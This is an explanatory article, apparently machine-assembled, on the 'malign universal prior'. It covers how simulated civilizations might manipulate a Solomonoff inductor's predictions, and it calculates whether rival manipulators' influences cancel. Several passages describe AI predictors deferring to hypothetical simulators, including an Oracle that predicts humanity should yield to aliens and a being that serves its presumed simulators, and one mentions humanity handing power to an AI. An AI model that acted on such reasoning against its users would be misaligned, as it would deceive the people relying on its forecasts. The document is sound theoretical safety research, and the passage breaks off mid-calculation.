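# Competition among would-be manipulators of the universal prior

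## How a universal prior gives influence to other civilizations

The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, is a probability distribution over strings of bits. A string's probability depends on the computer programs that would print it, and short programs count for far more than long ones. Philosophers and computer scientists study the prior as an idealized answer to the old question of what to expect before seeing any evidence. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that anyone who used this prior to make important decisions might in effect be taking predictions from other civilizations, which live inside some of the short programs and have their own aims. If one such civilization would try to influence those predictions, others with different aims presumably would too. The effect of their competition depends on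 how a single civilization could gain influence.

### The prior and its arithmetic

The definition needs a computer to run the programs on. This is the reference machine: a universal Turing machine, meaning a simple abstract computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A programming language would serve as well. For a string of bits x, Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the probability as

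P(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and the sum runs over every program that makes the machine print something beginning with x. (To avoid double counting, the sum leaves out programs that only add useless bits to the end of another program in it.) One can also picture someone feeding the machine coin flips in place of a program: P(x) is roughly the chance that the output begins with x. It is only roughly a chance because some programs stop printing, so that the probabilities can add up to less than one and need rescaling.

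An inductor is any person or system that predicts by conditioning this prior on its data. After seeing x, it assigns probability P(x1)/P(x) to the next bit being a 1. This amounts to eliminating every program whose output has disagreed with the data and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. A program's weight is its share of the inductor's probability, before or after data arrive. Its weight rises only when other programs are eliminated, so two programs that have both matched the data keep their original ratio.

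That ratio depends only on length. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a disadvantage of 10 bits is a factor of 1,024, 20 bits is about a million and 30 bits about a billion. Suppose only two programs fit an inductor's data, one 100 bits long and the other 103. The shorter has eight times the weight of the longer, so if their next predictions differ, the inductor gives the shorter program's prediction a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. Improbability can also be converted into bits. If the inhabitants of a simulated universe have a one in a thousand chance of doing something, a program needs about ten more bits to select the case in which they do it.

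A program's length also depends on the reference machine, but changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, since either machine can begin by loading an interpreter for the other. Neth explains that, because of this bound, priors built on different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate. But the fixed number may be large, so a universe with a very short description on one machine may have negligible weight on another.

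Because of the interpreter trick, the shortest route to a given output can lead through a different system. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which expands Christiano's argument, illustrates this with a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every character ten times. Python has a command that runs any text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any program in the new language is to type that one command with its characters repeated and put ordinary Python after it. If the new language had a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly every short program would bypass it. Xu suggests that the shortest route to predicting events in one universe may similarly lead through another universe.

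No algorithm can compute the prior exactly, so an inductor that uses it exactly is an idealization. Christiano had in mind people or systems that reason about the prior's general features and act on their best guess, without running the programs.

### Why the intended program is long

In Christiano's example, the owners of a camera collect a sequence of bits from it, condition the universal prior on that sequence, and use the predictions to make economically important decisions. They hope that most of the weight will go to the intended program, which predicts the data by modelling their world and the place in it where the data arise.

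The prior ignores running time, so the intended program can simulate the universe from its beginning without penalty. Xu points out that the starting conditions of a universe are probably easier to write down than those of the Earth or of a single room. The program's length comes mainly from specifying where in the universe to find the bits: which planet, which sensor on that planet, how the sensor moves, and how it turns light into zeros and ones. Nothing in fundamental physics singles out that location. Christiano judged the whole description to be much shorter than anything existing compression methods achieve, but still long enough that some quite different program might be shorter.

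### Christiano's argument

The rival program starts from a universe that is simpler to describe than ours and produces intelligent life. Christiano guessed that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could implement physics rich enough for this. Xu estimates the program's length using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The rule takes about 4 bytes in the most favourable language. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a procedure that reads out bits, and arrives at roughly 16 bytes, within a range of 10 to 1,000. The allowance for the starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. Small patterns that grow for ever or copy themselves exist in the Game of Life and a close variant, but nobody has shown that a pattern confined to an eight-by-eight square of cells leads to intelligence.

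Xu compares those 16 bytes with at least a megabyte of raw information that an inductor would have conditioned on by the time it made an important decision. This exaggerates the room available, because a short program can print a long string. The 16 bytes should instead be compared with the length of the intended program. Christiano estimated that civilizations of the relevant kind hold more than one part in a million, or perhaps one in a billion, of the prior, excluding programs that do nothing interesting. A single 16-byte program would start with a far smaller weight, 2^−128. Christiano's figure covers all such civilizations together, so the two are not directly comparable, but the gap between them gives some idea of how loose the estimates are.

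Given enough time, a civilization may control much of its universe and work out the laws and starting conditions exactly. If the laws turn out to be very simple in some formal language, its members can infer that their behaviour affects the universal prior in that language. The effect depends on the output channel, the rule by which a program reads bits out of the universe it computes. Xu gives a deliberately clumsy example: a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. Whoever moves the iron decides what the program prints. That rule is long, so the program has very little weight. Reading one particular cell of the Game of Life at fixed intervals is a much shorter rule. A civilization that wanted influence would therefore list the simplest ways of reading bits from its universe, estimate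 the weight of each, and arrange matter in the places those rules read.

It also needs something to send. In a passage quoted in the blog post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, Christiano describes the inhabitants searching the universes they care about for places where someone uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They favour places where the version in use puts a lot of probability mass on their own universe. They then pick one at random, with probability reflecting its importance and their leverage over it, and transmit the bits that an observer there will see, probably by running simulations of that world.

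If a civilization correctly guesses both the channel and the inductor, the program that contains it prints the inductor's data. The inductor cannot distinguish this program from the intended one by its record, so the program keeps its weight while worse predictors drop out. Such a civilization is a manipulator, meaning that it tries to influence an inductor by shaping the output of the programs that contain it. Christiano suspected that some fraction of manipulators would give accurate predictions indefinitely. He thought most would at some point distort a prediction for their own ends, losing weight as a result. The influence is foreign in both cases, because another civilization supplies the predictions, but it is malign only if the manipulator distorts them for its own purposes.

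Xu argues that a program which predicts well and later deceives need not be longer than one which only predicts well. The program contains the laws of a universe but no instruction to deceive. The plan to deceive comes from the reasoning of that universe's inhabitants, and it adds to the program's length only to the extent that they are unlikely to form it.

### The anthropic update

A manipulator's program has several penalties of its own: the bits needed to specify the laws of its universe and the output channel, the chance that the inhabitants never make the attempt, and the chance that they transmit some other inductor's data. The penalty for possibly not making the attempt can be small, since Christiano noted that a civilization with only a 1% chance of deciding to act would lose about 7 bits. Targeting the right inductor seems to take many more bits, because the inhabitants seem to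 face the same task as the intended program, which is to pick out one camera from everything that exists.

The anthropic update reduces this penalty. It is the predictive gain a manipulator gets by considering only strings on which an important decision depends, where the decision-maker uses a prior that favours the manipulator's universe. Manipulators have no reason to predict anything else, so they can concentrate on those strings. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable reference machine. By ignoring the others, a manipulator can give each remaining universe a million to a billion times as much predictive weight, a gain of 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is worth influencing, concentrating on those decisions adds another 10 bits. The intended program does not get this gain, because it would have to contain a definition of an important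 decision, whereas manipulators can work out which decisions matter by thinking about it.

These fractions are guesses, as Xu says, and the update does not identify a single inductor. Christiano calculates the remaining penalty as the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictions that the manipulators want to influence. If, for illustration, a civilization had a million equally attractive targets, the penalty would be about 20 bits for each.

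### Whether inhabitants can control an output channel

Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2021 that the inhabitants of a program cannot know how it converts their universe into output. In the standard picture, a Turing machine computes the universe on its work tapes and prints to a separate output tape that it never reads, so the output leaves no trace in the simulated world. The printing instructions are also independent of the instructions that run the physics, so for every machine that prints a 1 in given circumstances, an equally probable machine prints a 0. Cohen gave the example of a machine with 80 printing instructions, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing". Even inhabitants who understood their physics completely would face 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which greater intelligence could not reduce.

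On this view, a conspicuous landmark is no better a place to send a message from than anywhere else, and it may be worse. If the bits came from a very simple region, a much simpler universe could have produced the same bits, and the inductor would give that universe most of the weight. Cohen concluded that inhabitants should expect the channel to depend on the complicated features of their world, which they care about and would be reluctant to rearrange.

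Christiano granted this ignorance but denied that it settles the matter. The intended program also depends on an output rule, and nobody designed the camera to be easy for a simple rule to find. The manipulators only need to control output rules with more total weight than those that read the camera. As an arbitrary example, he supposed that a fraction 2^−1000 of all output rules read the camera, while perhaps 2^−600 read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could stage. That would give the manipulators a 400-bit advantage. They can also write the same data in many places and encodings, and ignore the rules they have no hope of affecting.

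The symmetry between zeros and ones barely weakens this reply. A manipulator transmits the whole string that the inductor has seen, followed by the continuation it wants the inductor to believe. If the channel swaps the digits, the program's output contradicts the data already seen, and the attempt fails in that program. Specifying whether the digits are swapped takes one bit, which the camera's program also needs. Christiano did think that a camera on Earth has a small advantage because it comes early in history, in a world where less is going on. A rule such as "find some interesting structure and read from it" would therefore reach it more easily than a late and crowded civilization.

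Timing is also a problem, because the simplest rule for reading a cell starts at the first moment of the universe, long before anyone exists to control it, and a channel that has already printed the wrong bits is useless. Xu replies, following Christiano, that the intended program also needs a late starting point, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions, so specifying a long delay need not make a program much longer. A channel might also sample its cell faster than any physical device could alter it, so the inhabitants would have to use a slower and somewhat longer rule.

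Later in the exchange, Cohen withdrew the claim of complete ignorance. The output of a surviving program is probably simple relative to the world that produces it, so writing a particular string somewhere makes the program more likely to print that string. He still thought this control was very slight, and estimated that a good guess about a controllable channel would take 18 to 150 bits, with a best estimate of 40. Adding his best guesses for the other steps brings the manipulators' route to 96 bits. He compared this with a program of about 30 bits that contains no planning civilization, and so would never switch to manipulative predictions. It makes the anthropic update directly, by selecting strings on which important decisions depend. Christiano doubted that this program would be simpler, because a search for some conspicuous signal that a civilization could build should be easier to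 specify than a search for important predictions.

Christiano has the better case on channels alone, since uncertainty about the readout is a problem for the camera too. The direct program is a more serious rival because a comparison with the camera does not address it. The two men had only intuitions about program length to judge it by.

Another objection, from *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the inhabitants cannot simulate anyone who truly uses the universal prior, because they live in a computable universe and the prior is not computable. They could study only computable substitutes, and a substitute good enough for practical use would probably favour fast programs over ones that simulate whole universes. One commenter replied that one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals of trustworthiness will sway it without building a second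 government to experiment on. Rough knowledge can therefore be enough for influence, but nobody has shown that it is enough in this case.

Christiano was mainly unsure whether any advanced civilization would want to manipulate the universal prior. Xu observes that the argument requires only one universe that has interested inhabitants and is simple enough compared with other programs that predict equally well. But the argument allows for more than one. If one civilization could and would try to influence an inductor, the same reasoning would lead others to target that inductor too, and there is no reason to expect them to want the same thing from it.

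## Foreign, malign and opposed influence defined

Writers on this subject often use "malign" for several things at once. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, for example, combines claims about who supplies the predictions, what the suppliers want, and how far the predictions move. The first claim can be true without the third when many rivals target the same inductor, since other civilizations can hold nearly all of the inductor's probability without changing its forecasts.

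### The forecast as a weighted sum

Suppose an inductor wants the probability that the next bit of its data will be a 1. If program i has weight wᵢ after the data so far and gives a 1 the probability fᵢ, the inductor's forecast is

f = Σ wᵢ fᵢ

A program that prints a string can only give a probability of 0 or 1. Representing a world with chance events takes a family of such programs, which share one model of the world and differ in the extra bits that determine how the chance events turn out. If programs with half of the family's weight print a 1, the family's forecast is 0.5. The inductor gives the same answer if each family is treated as a single program whose forecast can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

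Let h be the intended program's forecast. Three quantities then describe how the other programs affect the inductor's forecast. Their names are not standard, but the quantities follow directly from the sum above.

- The foreign share is the total weight of the programs in which another civilization produces the predictions.
- The gross push is Σ wᵢ |fᵢ − h|, which adds up each program's weight times the size of its departure from h.
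- The net push is Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − h), the same sum with signs, so that upward and downward departures offset each other.

Because the weights sum to 1, the net push is f − h, the inductor's forecast minus the intended program's. It is never larger in size than the gross push, and the two are equal in size only when every departure from h is in the same direction. Both sums include any crude predictors that depart from h by mistake, with no civilization behind them. The examples below leave these predictors out and use invented numbers.

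Take a case where h = 0.5. The intended program has 0.1 of the weight. Foreign civilizations that play straight, meaning that they give accurate predictions indefinitely, have 0.3 and also forecast 0.5. Manipulators that want a high forecast have 0.3 and forecast 1, and manipulators that want a low one have 0.3 and forecast 0. The inductor's forecast is

f = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5

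The foreign share is 0.9. The gross push is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the net push is 0.

Foreign influence is the foreign share of the weight, and malign influence is the part of that share that manipulators are using to distort predictions. In this example, 0.9 of the weight is foreign and 0.6 is malign, yet the inductor gives the answer the intended program would have given alone. Someone who looked only at the foreign share would conclude that outsiders had taken over the inductor, even though nothing looks wrong in the forecast.

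### Cancellation, dilution, crowding out and capture

The same starting point can be changed in several ways, and the forecast by itself does not always reveal which of them has happened.

| Case | Foreign share | Gross push | Net push | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators evenly opposed (0.3 each way) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One manipulator holds all 0.6 and wants a high forecast | 0.90 | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.80 |
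| Manipulators that want a low forecast give up | 0.86 | 0.21 | +0.21 | 0.71 |
| All manipulators give up | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The top row is cancellation, where the distortions are real but leave no net change in the prediction. The two sides must balance in total weight times departure, regardless of how many civilizations are on each side. One civilization with a weight of 0.3 can offset thirty with weights of 0.01 each.

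Dilution does not appear in the table because it changes none of the totals. If thirty civilizations equally share the weight of 0.3 that a single one held, each contributes a push of 0.005 instead of 0.15. The inductor's forecast is the same, but each manipulator has much less to gain. A civilization can also dilute its own influence by spreading its efforts over more inductors, since each inductor then gets a smaller part of the civilization's weight.

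Crowding out happens when rivals make the attempt no longer worthwhile for some manipulators. The programs that contain those civilizations still exist, but they no longer print the inductor's data, so they are eliminated and the weights of the remaining programs scale up. If only the manipulators that want a low forecast give up, the forecast rises to 0.71, so having fewer manipulators can increase the distortion. If both sides give up, the forecast returns to 0.5, the same value as under cancellation, but without any attempts to distort it.

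In the capture case, one party supplies all of the push. The foreign share and the gross push are the same as in the evenly opposed case, and only the net push differs. Several civilizations that wanted the same forecast would produce the same numbers, so showing that one party has captured an inductor also requires breaking down the net push by civilization.

An exact balance may also last for only one prediction, so the gross push is worth tracking even when the net push is zero. Suppose the manipulators in the top row are evenly opposed and the next bit is 1, which eliminates those that forecast 0. After rescaling, the intended program still has 0.1 and the straight players still have 0.3, but the manipulators that forecast 1 now have 0.6. If they all want the same thing from the next prediction, they can move it as far as the single manipulator in the second row could.

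Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, describes such a situation in a passage that Cole Wyeth (2025) quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. In Wyeth's terms, an inductor lives in a universe called Predictoria, and a civilization in another universe, Adversaria, wants to influence it. Dai imagines Adversaria running a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each a full physical reconstruction with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. Each simulation has roughly the weight of the real Predictoria, so together they far outweigh it. The inductor should then expect constant departures from ordinary physics, perhaps in many directions because different simulators want different things. Dai says Predictoria would have strong reason to study the distribution of these departures "instead of assuming that they cancel each other out". Even when the total influence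 is large, the net influence depends on the simulations' weights and the simulators' aims, which Dai does not estimate.

Whether two manipulators are opposed can also depend on the decision. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (David Matolcsi, 2024) describes an Oracle, a superintelligent system that always tries to give the most accurate prediction it can. Humanity asks it whether the president will approve of the decision ten years later if humanity goes to war with neighbouring aliens, and if it accepts their territorial demands instead. Ordinary evidence favours war, but the Oracle concludes that it is probably in one of many simulations that take little compute and were built to influence Oracles like itself. It also concludes that the builders are more likely to share the aliens' values than humanity's. It expects them to show it an approving president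 if humanity gives in, so it predicts that giving in will turn out better.

Simulators with more human values would push the other way, so on this question the net push would be smaller than the gross push. But Matolcsi adds that all possible simulators share an interest in humanity handing power to an AI that would work out the distribution of the simulators' values and serve it. If an inductor had to predict the results of such a handover, the same rivals would all push in one direction.

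Manipulators can push a yes-or-no forecast in only two directions, but they can push a longer prediction in many. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, people ask an inductor to predict what someone will write after a year of thinking in a sealed room. Alien civilizations try to make it predict a message that would let them take over the system that reads it. Suppose two of them have 0.3 of the weight each and favour different messages. The inductor gives each alien message a probability of about 30%, and spreads the remaining 40% over everything the person might actually write. The civilizations' rivalry does not restore the forecast that the intended program would give. For predictions like this, we have to calculate the gross and net push separately for each possible message.

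### Large shares without distortion, small shares with it

An inductor's forecasts can be accurate even when almost all of its probability is foreign. If the intended program has a weight of 0.001 and civilizations that don't distort their predictions have the other 0.999, the foreign share is 99.9% and the gross push is zero. Xu considered a similar possibility for unimportant decisions, which manipulators have little reason to influence. Some civilizations might just want to make good predictions, and they could outperform other programs by concentrating on versions of the prior that favour them. Xu was unsure whether to call this malign. One reason to call it malign is that such civilizations might want to make our universe more predictable. Under the definitions above, their influence would become malign only if they distorted a prediction to do that.

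A manipulator that is waiting for its moment looks the same as an honest player, because its forecasts match h until it distorts a prediction for its own ends. Until then its influence is foreign but not yet malign, and a gross push of zero now is no guide to what the gross push will be later.

A foreign civilization can decide an outcome even when the intended program has nearly all the weight. Suppose engineers will cancel a rocket launch if the inductor's forecast puts the chance of an explosion above 1%. The intended program has 98% of the weight and puts the chance at 0.1%. A foreign manipulator has the other 2%, agrees with the intended program about everything else, and predicts an explosion with certainty. The inductor's forecast is then about 2.1%, so the engineers cancel the launch.

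If the launch is cancelled, nobody learns whether the rocket would have exploded, so the manipulator loses no weight. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, one commenter argued that enough data removes the problem, because in the long run the inductor predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, and a manipulator that distorts its predictions loses its influence. Another replied that malign behaviour requires only that some important decisions give no feedback, and that the agents can recognize which ones. The long-run guarantee only limits errors that show up in the data, so it does not rule out a false prediction that leads to a cancelled launch.

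A comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* similarly separates weight from distortion. The first task the commenter describes is to keep the correct hypothesis's weight comparable to the weights of the malicious ones. The second is to make good decisions when both kinds of hypothesis have substantial weight, which is easiest when their predictions agree.

By contrast, a definition that someone proposed in the comments on Wyeth's post depends only on weight once the motive is given. It calls a civilization M malign with respect to an inductor A if, after A's observations, the real world is less probable than a world in which M simulates all of those observations in order to invade A's prior. In the evenly opposed example, if a single civilization held each 0.3, both would count as malign whether or not they cancel out, since the intended program has only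 0.1. The manipulator that stops the rocket launch would not count, because its 2% is far below the intended program's 98%. The definition also tests each civilization separately, so if sixty civilizations had 0.01 each and all pushed the same way, none would count as malign, though together they would have six times the weight of the intended program.

A departure from the baseline h is not necessarily an error. If the inductor's data do come from a manipulator's simulation, the manipulator can make its own forecast come true, and the intended program will be wrong. Wyeth originally thought this rebutted the claim that the prior is malign. He reasoned that if the inductor has good reason to think it is in a simulation and the simulators will intervene, its users should expect the same, so there is no attack. He partly changed his mind because Solomonoff induction does not assume that it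 is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. He thinks manipulators may be able to exploit this apparent mistake.

One of Matolcsi's arguments supports keeping h as the baseline even if the inductor is probably in a simulation. Much more usually depends on a decision in the real world than on the same decision in a simulation that takes little compute. People who rely on the forecast should therefore care mainly about getting the real case right, which is the case the intended program describes.

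### Three kinds of rivalry

Manipulators in different universes belong to different programs and cannot change what each other's programs print. They compete only through their programs' weights in the inductor's sum, where a universe whose program is 10 bits shorter than its rivals' can outweigh a thousand of them. The rivals also cannot observe one another directly. Wyeth lists this as one of the obstacles for Adversaria, which may have to coordinate with similar universes even though computable universes cannot compute the universal prior and may find it hard to reason about each other.

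Factions within one universe, by contrast, may want the same output channel. If the channel reads a single cell, the faction that controls that cell decides the output, and the other faction contributes nothing to the sum. If they fight over the cell, both may lose. Suppose two factions target different inductors and control alternate bits. Over 20 bits, each inductor receives 10 that were meant for the other. If the two data strings are unrelated, the output has about a one in a thousand chance of matching a given inductor's data.

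Factions with the same target have less to disagree about at first, because they all need to transmit the same record. They differ only on whether to turn, when, and in which direction. Michael Cohen, who doubted that inhabitants could control a channel at all, also thought that a faction in favour of turning would struggle to win support. If the inhabitants believed that their world would stop running once its output was wrong, far more of them would want to keep it running than to risk it for influence elsewhere. If factions can use separate channels, each channel belongs to a different program with its own weight, and the channels' contributions add up as those of separate universes do.

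Manipulators also compete with harmless programs, which include the intended program, any program that predicts well without containing a civilization that plans, and civilizations that play straight. Although harmless programs have no opposing aims, they reduce pushes in every direction by holding weight that manipulators would otherwise have. In the capture case, for example, removing the civilizations that play straight would raise the net push from 0.30 to 0.43, even though it would lower the foreign share from 0.90 to 0.86.

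## Whether opposed influences cancel out

The objection that rival manipulators would cancel one another out appears in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* under the heading "Canceling Influence". It has five premises:

1. Many manipulators target the same inductor.
2. They have comparable weight.
3. They care about the same decision.
4. Their preferences are symmetric, so that on average as many of them push one way as the other.
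5. They can work this out for themselves, so they expect to gain very little and do not try.

The objection does not depend entirely on the last premise, because the other four still imply that if some manipulators try anyway, their efforts should cancel. Xu mainly disputes that the weights are comparable and that the manipulators care about the same decision, though he also suggests that a hundred equally strong rivals could each act with a 1% chance. A small expected gain may or may not deter manipulators, depending on what they would have to give up to make an attempt. If some do try, their numbers, weights and aims determine whether their distortions cancel.

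### How much random opposition leaves over

Even if the first four premises hold, the cancellation is incomplete. Suppose n manipulators have equal weight and all care about a yes-or-no question to which the intended program gives a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that each is equally likely to want a high or a low forecast, regardless of what the others want. The net push averages zero over many such questions, but the two sides will rarely balance exactly on any one of them, just as a hundred coin tosses rarely give exactly fifty heads.

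If each manipulator contributes a push of size a, the gross push is na. Because the directions are independent, the average of the squared net push is na². The typical net push is the square root of that, a√n, so

typical net push / gross push = 1/√n

With 100 manipulators, the net push is typically about 10% of the gross push, and with 10,000 it is about 1%. In the earlier example, manipulators held 0.6 of the weight and the gross push was 0.30. A hundred equal manipulators would typically move that forecast by 0.03, which could change a close decision, while ten thousand would move it by 0.003.

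The balance gets worse if the manipulators keep distorting predictions that the inductor can check. About half of them are wrong each time and drop out. At a probability of 0.5, half the weight behind the honest forecasts drops out too, so the manipulators as a group keep their share of 0.6. After ten such predictions, about ten of the original ten thousand would remain, and the typical net push would have grown from 0.003 to about 0.1. Manipulators who distort only predictions that nobody can check avoid these losses, so they can stay numerous and balanced for much longer.

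### How evenly the weight is spread

The calculation above assumes equal weights, but each extra byte in a program's length divides its weight by 256. In reply to the objection, Xu therefore argues that one simple universe may have most of the influence over any given version of the prior. That universe may differ between reference machines, since the published Game of Life programs he cites range from 6 to 96 bytes in different programming languages.

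Suppose there is exactly one manipulator at each program length, starting from the shortest program that contains one. The shortest then has as much weight as all the others combined. Even if they all oppose it, they can reduce its influence but cannot reverse it.

But the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit, so the number of manipulators probably grows with length too. If it grew as 2^(0.9k), where k is the number of bits beyond the shortest manipulator's program, each extra bit would multiply the number of manipulators by about 1.87 and halve the weight of each. The combined weight at each length would then be about 93% of the previous length's. The first ten lengths would contain about 600 manipulators, which together would hold half of the manipulators' total weight.

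The table compares this case with slower and faster growth, using growth rates that are illustrations rather than estimates. In every row, there is one manipulator at the shortest length, and each manipulator pushes in a random direction. The fourth column shows how many equally weighted manipulators would produce the same typical net push as the unevenly weighted ones.

| Growth in manipulators per extra bit | Programs holding half the weight | Share of the simplest manipulator | Equivalent number of equal manipulators | Typical net push, as a share of gross |
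|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one at each length) | 1 | 50% | 3 | 58% |
| 1.41 times, or 2^0.5 | about 2 | 29% | 7.5 | 36% |
| 1.87 times, or 2^0.9 | about 600 | 6.7% | 119 | 9% |
| 1.99 times, or 2^0.99 | about 6 × 10^29 | 0.7% | about 10,600 | 1% |

Xu's reply is right for the first two rows, where one or two programs dominate. In the third row, no single program dominates, and more than 90% of the gross push typically cancels. Even so, a few hundred programs cancel only as well as 119 equally weighted ones would, because the simplest still have much more weight than the rest. The number of manipulators cannot double with every extra bit forever, because their total weight would then grow without limit, and the prior's probabilities add up to at most 1. But the growth can come arbitrarily close to doubling, so the definition of the prior alone does not guarantee that a few manipulators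 dominate.

How much cancels also depends on the assumption that there is only one manipulator at the shortest length. Xu allows an eight-by-eight square for a starting pattern in the Game of Life. This gives 2^64 possible patterns, which all take the same number of bits to specify in his accounting. If one in a billion of them led to a civilization that tried to influence inductors, there would be about 18 billion manipulators of equal weight, or over 2 billion after allowing for rotations and mirror images. If their aims were independent, their influences would almost entirely cancel. If only one pattern worked, there would be no other manipulator in this group to cancel its influence. Most of the influence may therefore come from a single set of simple laws even if no single civilization has most of it.

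A reader who reviewed Xu's post asks for the count that would settle this, warning that in a verbal argument "it's hard to count the number of pigeons versus the number of holes". The reviewer asks how many universes full of planning agents there are among programs below a given length, and how many people who make decisions with the universal prior there are among programs below some other length. The reviewer adds that the two groups might even live in the same program, since both need universes that allow huge computations. The reviewer calls these the central questions and asks for at least an attempt at numbers, or an illustration of what makes them hard to estimate. Nobody supplies such a count in the comments on Xu's post, or in Wyeth's later post and its comments.

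To judge whether the influences cancel, we would need to know how the number of manipulators grows with program length and how many there are at the shortest lengths, not just a total. The second and fourth rows of the table differ only in the growth rate, but the typical net push is 36% of the gross push in the second and 1% in the fourth.

### Whether rivals care about the same decision

Xu's other main reply is that civilizations with different values care about different decisions. For any one decision, very few universes may be both simple enough to matter and home to a civilization that cares about the result. For example, a civilization that wants only to spread a particular form of life might ignore a dispute over mining rights on a dead planet.

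How much this helps him also depends on how the number of manipulators grows with length. Suppose one manipulator in a hundred cares about a certain decision. If there is one manipulator at each length, the interested ones are on average a hundred bits apart, so the simplest of them will usually face no serious opposition. If the number of manipulators instead grows by a factor of 1.87 per bit, the first interested one appears only about seven bits after the first manipulator of any kind, and the number of interested ones then grows at the same rate. Their weights are therefore spread about as evenly as those of the whole group, and their pushes cancel about as well. Their combined weight is roughly a hundredth of the whole group's, which reduces their influence relative to the intended program but doesn't let any one of them win.

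The decisions that manipulators most want to influence are also the most likely to interest many of them. When a commenter asked where any of this would matter, Xu answered that it would matter for any decision that controls a substantial allocation of resources. Resources are useful for almost any goal, so these decisions should attract rivals with very different values. The reply that manipulators care about different decisions works better for specialized ones, such as whether to preserve a particular species.

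### Whether captured universes add to the imbalance

Weights that start out comparable might not stay comparable. In a passage he labels highly experimental speculation, Xu considers manipulators who take over a universe whose inhabitants used the universal prior for important decisions. The manipulators would naturally use that universe to influence the prior again, and with more universes to transmit from, they could take over still more. In the limit, the civilizations that are simplest according to any fixed version of the prior might have most of the influence over that version.

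Xu doubts that the effect is large, because additional universes with longer programs add little to the weight of the simplest one. He concludes that it "might be quite strong, or might amount to nothing". The table shows why both are possible. With one manipulator at each length, the simplest has half the weight, so capturing every rival's universe would only double its influence. If the number of manipulators grows 1.87 times with each added bit, the simplest starts with 6.7% of the weight, and capturing every rival's universe would multiply its influence by about 15. With growth of 1.99 times, the factor would be about 145.

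Capture can make the most difference where the manipulators' weights start out most even, which is also where opposed influences cancel best. But the same conditions make capture hard to begin. A civilization with 0.7% of the manipulators' weight cannot easily take over a universe through a forecast that thousands of rivals are also trying to influence. It would need an early advantage, such as a decision that few others cared about or a reference machine that favoured its own universe. If it succeeded, the captured programs would stop opposing one another, but the manipulators' total weight might hardly change, since many of the captured universes would have contained manipulators anyway.

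### Whether the rivals share some aims

Treating the directions as random also assumes that manipulators have no common leaning. Suppose that manipulators with 55% of the total weight want a high forecast and the rest want a low one, again on a question where the intended program predicts 0.5. The net push from this leaning is 10% of the gross push, however many manipulators there are. The typical random imbalance shrinks as their number grows, from about 10% of the gross push with a hundred manipulators to about 1% with ten thousand.

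Would-be manipulators may share some preferences. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth suggests that even if different simulating civilizations fail to coordinate, regularities in their values may make them "push in a common direction". The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy goes further in a review of Xu's post. She imagines a field called metacosmology, which would study the distribution of universes with simple laws that produce intelligent life, and of the minds and civilizations that arise in them. Nobody could predict the details of any one civilization, but she thinks some statistical properties of the distribution could be estimated.

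Kosoy illustrates this with a story in which wizards summon an extremely intelligent being to save their world. The being wonders why it is in this role rather than, say, living as a milkmaid. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation made by a civilization that wanted to influence such a being, estimates what the simulators want, and starts doing it. The story requires that the simulators' wishes do not cancel out. Kosoy does not say what those wishes would be.

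A commenter on Wyeth's post doubts that an inductor in a simulation could learn anything about what its simulators want, because if every mathematically possible universe exists, so do simulators with every possible set of values. This would follow only if all sets of values had equal weight. The universal prior gives more weight to universes with shorter programs, and evolution or competition within those universes may favour some values over others. The weighted mixture could therefore favour some values even if it includes every possible set. The commenter is right, though, that a list of possible universes is not enough, since someone would also have to work out the weights.

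Another commenter on Xu's post argues that opposition is built into the values of living things, because intelligent beings identify with the traits that distinguish them from their neighbours and spend much of their effort opposing their neighbours' values. The commenter thinks these differences would cancel out across a whole civilization, and that an intergalactic war over what to output is more likely than coordinated influence. Xu answers that exponentially falling weights and trade between distant civilizations make such a war unlikely. However, the exponential weights do little to separate factions in the same universe, because its laws and starting conditions add the same length to each faction's program. The weights strongly favour one faction only if it controls a much simpler output channel.

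Nearly every civilization could use more resources, but each would want them for its own purposes. Xu's example of a decision worth manipulating is what program people should write and run next. Each manipulator would prefer a program that served its own values, so there is no obvious common direction. But if the inductor's owners asked whether things would go well if they relied on its predictions for more of their decisions, almost every manipulator would gain from a yes. They would therefore push the same way, much like Matolcsi's simulators when the question is whether to hand power to an AI that would serve them. Symmetry is therefore a more plausible assumption about which manipulator gains resources than about whether any manipulator does.

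### Why balanced aims do not restore accuracy

So far the intended program's forecast has been 0.5, halfway between the forecasts that the two sides want. Equal weight on each side gives equal pushes only when the intended program's forecast is at that midpoint.

Keep the weights of the evenly opposed example, but let the intended program (0.1) and the straight players (0.3) forecast 0.9 instead of 0.5. The manipulators (0.3 each way) still forecast 1 and 0. The inductor's forecast is

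f = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.66

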